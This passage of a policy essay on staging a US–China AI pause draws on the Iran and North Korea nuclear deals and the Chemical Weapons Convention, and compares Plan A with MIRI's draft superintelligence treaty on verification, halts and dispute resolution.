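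2. **Iranian measures, October to January.** Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104. It shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and kept no more than 300 kilograms. It also removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak and filled it with concrete.
3. **The inspectors' report, 16 January 2016.** The IAEA reported that Iran had completed the required steps.
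4. **Implementation Day, the same day.** The waivers and legislation took effect, and Iran could again sell oil freely to Europe and use much of its frozen money.

The trigger worked because the parties had agreed in advance on a list of things that inspectors could count or see, so they didn't have to decide whether Iran had become trustworthy. Because the Western governments had prepared the legal documents in October, Iran didn't have to wait for another vote after doing its part.

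Iran nevertheless went first, and some of its measures were much easier to reverse than others. It could reinstall centrifuges from storage, but it couldn't easily get its uranium back from Russia. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, therefore added his own condition that Iran would not ship out the uranium or alter the Arak reactor until the IAEA had closed its investigation into Iran's past weapons work. The agency's board closed it on 15 December, and the uranium left on 28 December. In effect, both sides held back whatever would hurt them most to lose.

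American officials estimated that the measures also lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. An early cap on AI clusters could likewise slow any later breakout, and it would be in place before the parties rely on monitors to catch one.

After Implementation Day, the deal depended on continuing compliance. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, the dispute could last at most 24 days before Iran had to comply or be in breach. If a party complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions could return in about 65 days. Russia and China could not veto their return, because the sanctions would come back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

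### What the collapse of the Iran agreement shows

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the enrichment limits, and the only recorded breaches were two small excesses in its stock of heavy water. Trump objected that the main limits would expire, that the deal didn't cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region, and that the inspections were inadequate.

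Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. From mid-2019 it exceeded them one at a time, first the limit on its uranium stockpile and then the limit on enrichment. In 2021 it began enriching to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany then started the process for restoring United Nations sanctions, which returned that September.

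This history is weak evidence against the triggers, though it is sometimes told as proof that verified agreements don't last. The inspectors' report activated the exchange as planned, and the United States, the first party to leave, did so without a finding that Iran had broken the nuclear limits. Better inspections could have answered one of Trump's objections, but not those about the deal's expiry dates and Iran's missiles.

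It also doesn't show that Iran would have complied to the end. The limits had applied for little more than two years when the United States left the deal, and some of the most valuable ones still had years to run.

In an AI pause, then, each side has to consider what position it would be in if the other left for a reason unrelated to cheating. A continuing condition that requires only clean findings doesn't cover this case, since the findings may be clean on the day the rival withdraws. The schedule above should treat a rival's withdrawal as a separate event, with a notice period of at least two months, the time needed to restart training.

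### The 1994 agreement with North Korea

The Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea began with a sensible step, but the second step was poor. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon within a month, under IAEA monitoring. In return, it would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two modern nuclear power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons.

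The negotiators postponed the question of how much plutonium North Korea had already made, which had helped cause the crisis. North Korea had to satisfy the IAEA about its past production after a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete but before the key nuclear parts arrived. It would finish dismantling the old reactors only when the new ones were ready.

The freeze started on time and lasted eight years. The reactor project, which an international consortium estimated would cost $4.6 billion, fell far behind. The contract took more than a year to negotiate, and the builders didn't pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002, when the project was originally supposed to be almost finished. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, and deliveries were often late.

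The delay to the reactors also delayed the inspections. The IAEA said that checking North Korea's past production would take three or four years, so the United States wanted the checks to begin early. North Korea replied that they weren't due yet. Both positions were defensible, because the agreement set a point by which North Korea had to satisfy the inspectors but no date for the checks to start.

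Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. American officials confronted it in October 2002 and later said it had admitted this, but North Korea denied making the admission. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

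Critics say North Korea collected oil for years while it cheated. Defenders reply that without the freeze, North Korea could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs. Both are probably right. A sequence that stalls after its first step can still be worthwhile if that step is valuable in itself, as the freeze was. But the freeze covered only what inspectors could already watch, and the step that might have led them to look at other sites depended on a construction project.

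The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, relies on a timetable instead. Each member declares its weapons within 30 days of joining and destroys 1% of the most dangerous ones within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten, while inspectors watch. Russia and the United States missed the last deadline and finished in 2017 and 2023 respectively. The other members put up with the delay, presumably in part because inspectors could report how much each country had destroyed.

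### What Plan A requires before training stops

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which describes a deal between the United States and China in 2029. The project's *AI 2040* offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and the group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

The plan halts training twice. The first halt comes early, after each country declares its computing infrastructure, and covers new training runs worldwide, according to *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1's unofficial guide to the plan. During this halt, monitors probably check only that data centres are running inference, not training. After long negotiations, training resumes under much closer monitoring, and companies publish their methods. The second halt starts in 2035, when AI systems match the best human experts, and lasts until 2040.

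Plan A halts training before its best evidence is available. This is the reverse of the worked schedule, which starts with a cap, but it makes sense because inspectors can use cruder tools to check that nobody is training than to judge whether each training run is permitted. However, the loss is larger if a rival has hidden a lot of chips.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan tries to limit that loss in three steps. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate the existing ones, and finally move nearly all of the existing chips into data centres that both sides can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

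Gan's equations allow a rough check on that last figure. A secret project that devoted 1.5% of the initial chips entirely to research, and could get no more, would need about 15 years to make the progress that takes 18 months at full speed in his scenario. If its supply doubled every six months, as computing power does elsewhere in the model, it would need only three and a half years. Gan took several of his numbers from the AI Futures Project, so this isn't independent support for the figure. But it does show why control of new chips comes first in the plan. Without that control, finding 98.5% of the old chips would delay a secret project far less.

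Plan A is also meant to make the deal reversible. Kokotajlo worries that if the deal broke down after several years, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The countries would therefore arrange for any data centres built after the deal began to be destroyed if it ended. China might build its new centres in Canada, and the United States might build its own in Mongolia, so that each could seize or destroy its rival's centres without attacking the rival's home territory. Alternatively, each could hold a switch that disables the other's chips.

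A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are on their way, while the signal for destroying data centres might be a judgement by experts, who often disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI could also gain by provoking the destruction of both sides' chips. The essay adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. At one point in the scenario, the two countries disagree over a new training method, and their presidents threaten and shout at each other over the phone until they reach a compromise.

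Supporters of Plan A reply that even this would be better than the status quo, and that critics are welcome to propose something better. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers no deal, but a government deciding whether to give its rival a switch for its own data centres will want to know what happens before anyone uses it.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the first step. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. He argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which learn a lot from them. This would make the first step unconditional. The United States would be accepting some loss without any evidence, so by the rule above its first regulations should be mild or easy to undo.

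### What the draft superintelligence treaty requires

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much longer halt in MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would stop progress towards AI that is far smarter than people at every mental task until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. An appendix sets out stages for reaching the final agreement.

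In its final form, the agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 Chinese model that took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

To support the ban, governments find existing chips through intelligence, sales records and inspections, track new ones from the factory, and check how owners use their chips. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned level but only 18 days to reach the level that requires approval. The rule therefore protects the higher limit well, but small groups could break the lower one without anyone noticing.

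Scher and colleagues would begin the halt without waiting for better chips. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to data centres, and tamper-resistant features on the chips would later allow fewer inspections and more uses. They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time, though advances in AI could weaken it. They also acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

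| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind the halt | For the first halt, declarations and checks that data centres only run existing models; for the second, years of audits | Located chips, monitored facilities and inspectors on site |
| How long it lasts | The first until the countries agree how to resume, the second about five years | Until superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps decades |
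| Who settles disputes | The governments, by bargaining | An executive council, at first only the United States and China |
| Response to a breakdown or violation | Destruction of data centres built since the deal | Sanctions, and disruption of dangerous projects if needed |

Both proposals rely on physical inspection instead of waiting for perfect technology, which fits the finding in *Verification for International AI Governance* that existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements. They differ mainly over how long a deal can last. The AI Futures Project expects a halt meant to be complete and lasting to collapse within about a decade, and wants to spend that time using better AI to make AI safer. Scher and colleagues consider that approach too dangerous. Anyone who shares their view of the risk will need evidence that holds up for decades, which makes detecting hidden chips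 and small experiments much more important.

The draft treaty's council is a more definite procedure than a telephone call between presidents, but it has only two members, so it can still deadlock. Neither state would easily accept a third country with a casting vote. A technical panel that answers a narrow question might be more acceptable, and the question at each step of the worked schedule is meant to be that narrow.

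### How staging goes wrong

A party may take the benefits of the early steps and never complete the later ones. In the worked schedule, the follower has the stronger temptation to keep the cap and delay the monitors, because the cap slows the leader while the follower is still catching up. The first sign would be repeated new excuses for missing installation dates, from a state that is quick to claim whatever it is owed. The interim deal with Iran suggests releasing benefits in small amounts as the work gets done. The cap could start at the size of the largest past run and tighten only as monitors go in, say by a tenth for each tenth of the declared clusters they cover. A state that stopped installing monitors would then get no further restraint from its rival.

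A dispute can also delay unrelated steps. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. American inspectors visited in May 1999, after months of talks and a large promise of food aid that officials described as separate, and found empty tunnels. Negotiators should worry when one site comes up at every meeting and technicians elsewhere have stopped work.

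The Iran agreement's 24-day limit is a good model for resolving inspection disputes. Iran had 14 days to satisfy the inspectors. If it failed, a commission of eight had seven days to decide by at least five votes, and Iran then had three days to comply. An AI agreement could add that during a dispute, work on undisputed sites continues and neither side moves to the next step or back to the previous one. A time limit doesn't help if the deciding body can split evenly, as it could with only two members.

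The first step is risky in itself because a list of large clusters is also a list of targets for spies, hackers and missiles. If the process stops there, both sides will be more vulnerable and neither will be more restrained. A government that fears this will probably declare only the sites it thinks its rival already knows about, so inspectors should be suspicious of a declaration that exactly matches the public satellite record.

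One fix is for each state to declare its total number of chips openly and hand over its list of sites in encrypted form, with a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change. Inspectors then choose entries at random, and the state unlocks only those. If it lists 200 sites and inspectors choose 20, the other 180 stay secret, but the state can't know in advance which 20 they will choose, so every entry has to be accurate. Inspectors would still have to look for unlisted sites through chip sales and intelligence. Encryption also does little to hide sites that satellites can see, so it is mainly useful for smaller ones.

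Slow steps may be the hardest problem for an AI pause, because the response window keeps shrinking while diplomats negotiate. If computing power doubled every six months during the 18 months before the halt, both sides would have eight times as much when it began as when they signed. In Gan's model, that would make research about 2.8 times as fast. A secret project that would have taken a year to become dangerous at the time of signing might then take less than half as long.

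This is a good argument against delaying restraint until trust has grown. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries begin with shared approaches to narrow technical risks, and discuss limits only after gradually building confidence. Such talks are much easier to start than inspections and could run alongside step 1. They would be a poor reason to postpone that step, because a state learns more about a rival by checking its declarations than by hearing about its safety practices.

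Every few months, the panel can publish estimates of how long monitors would take to catch a secret project and how long the parties would have to respond. If the detection time is falling more slowly than the response time, the parties are becoming less able to catch a secret project in time, even if every step of the schedule is on time. They could then bring forward the limit on new clusters, which they can check from satellite images before the monitors are ready. In the worked schedule, this limit starts at month six, so computing power would roughly double before the halt instead of growing eightfold, provided that nobody fills existing sites with new chips.

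They can also start the slowest work before the schedule begins, without waiting for any rival to sign. Kokotajlo wants engineers to start building verification devices now, including kits that would restrict existing data centres to inference.
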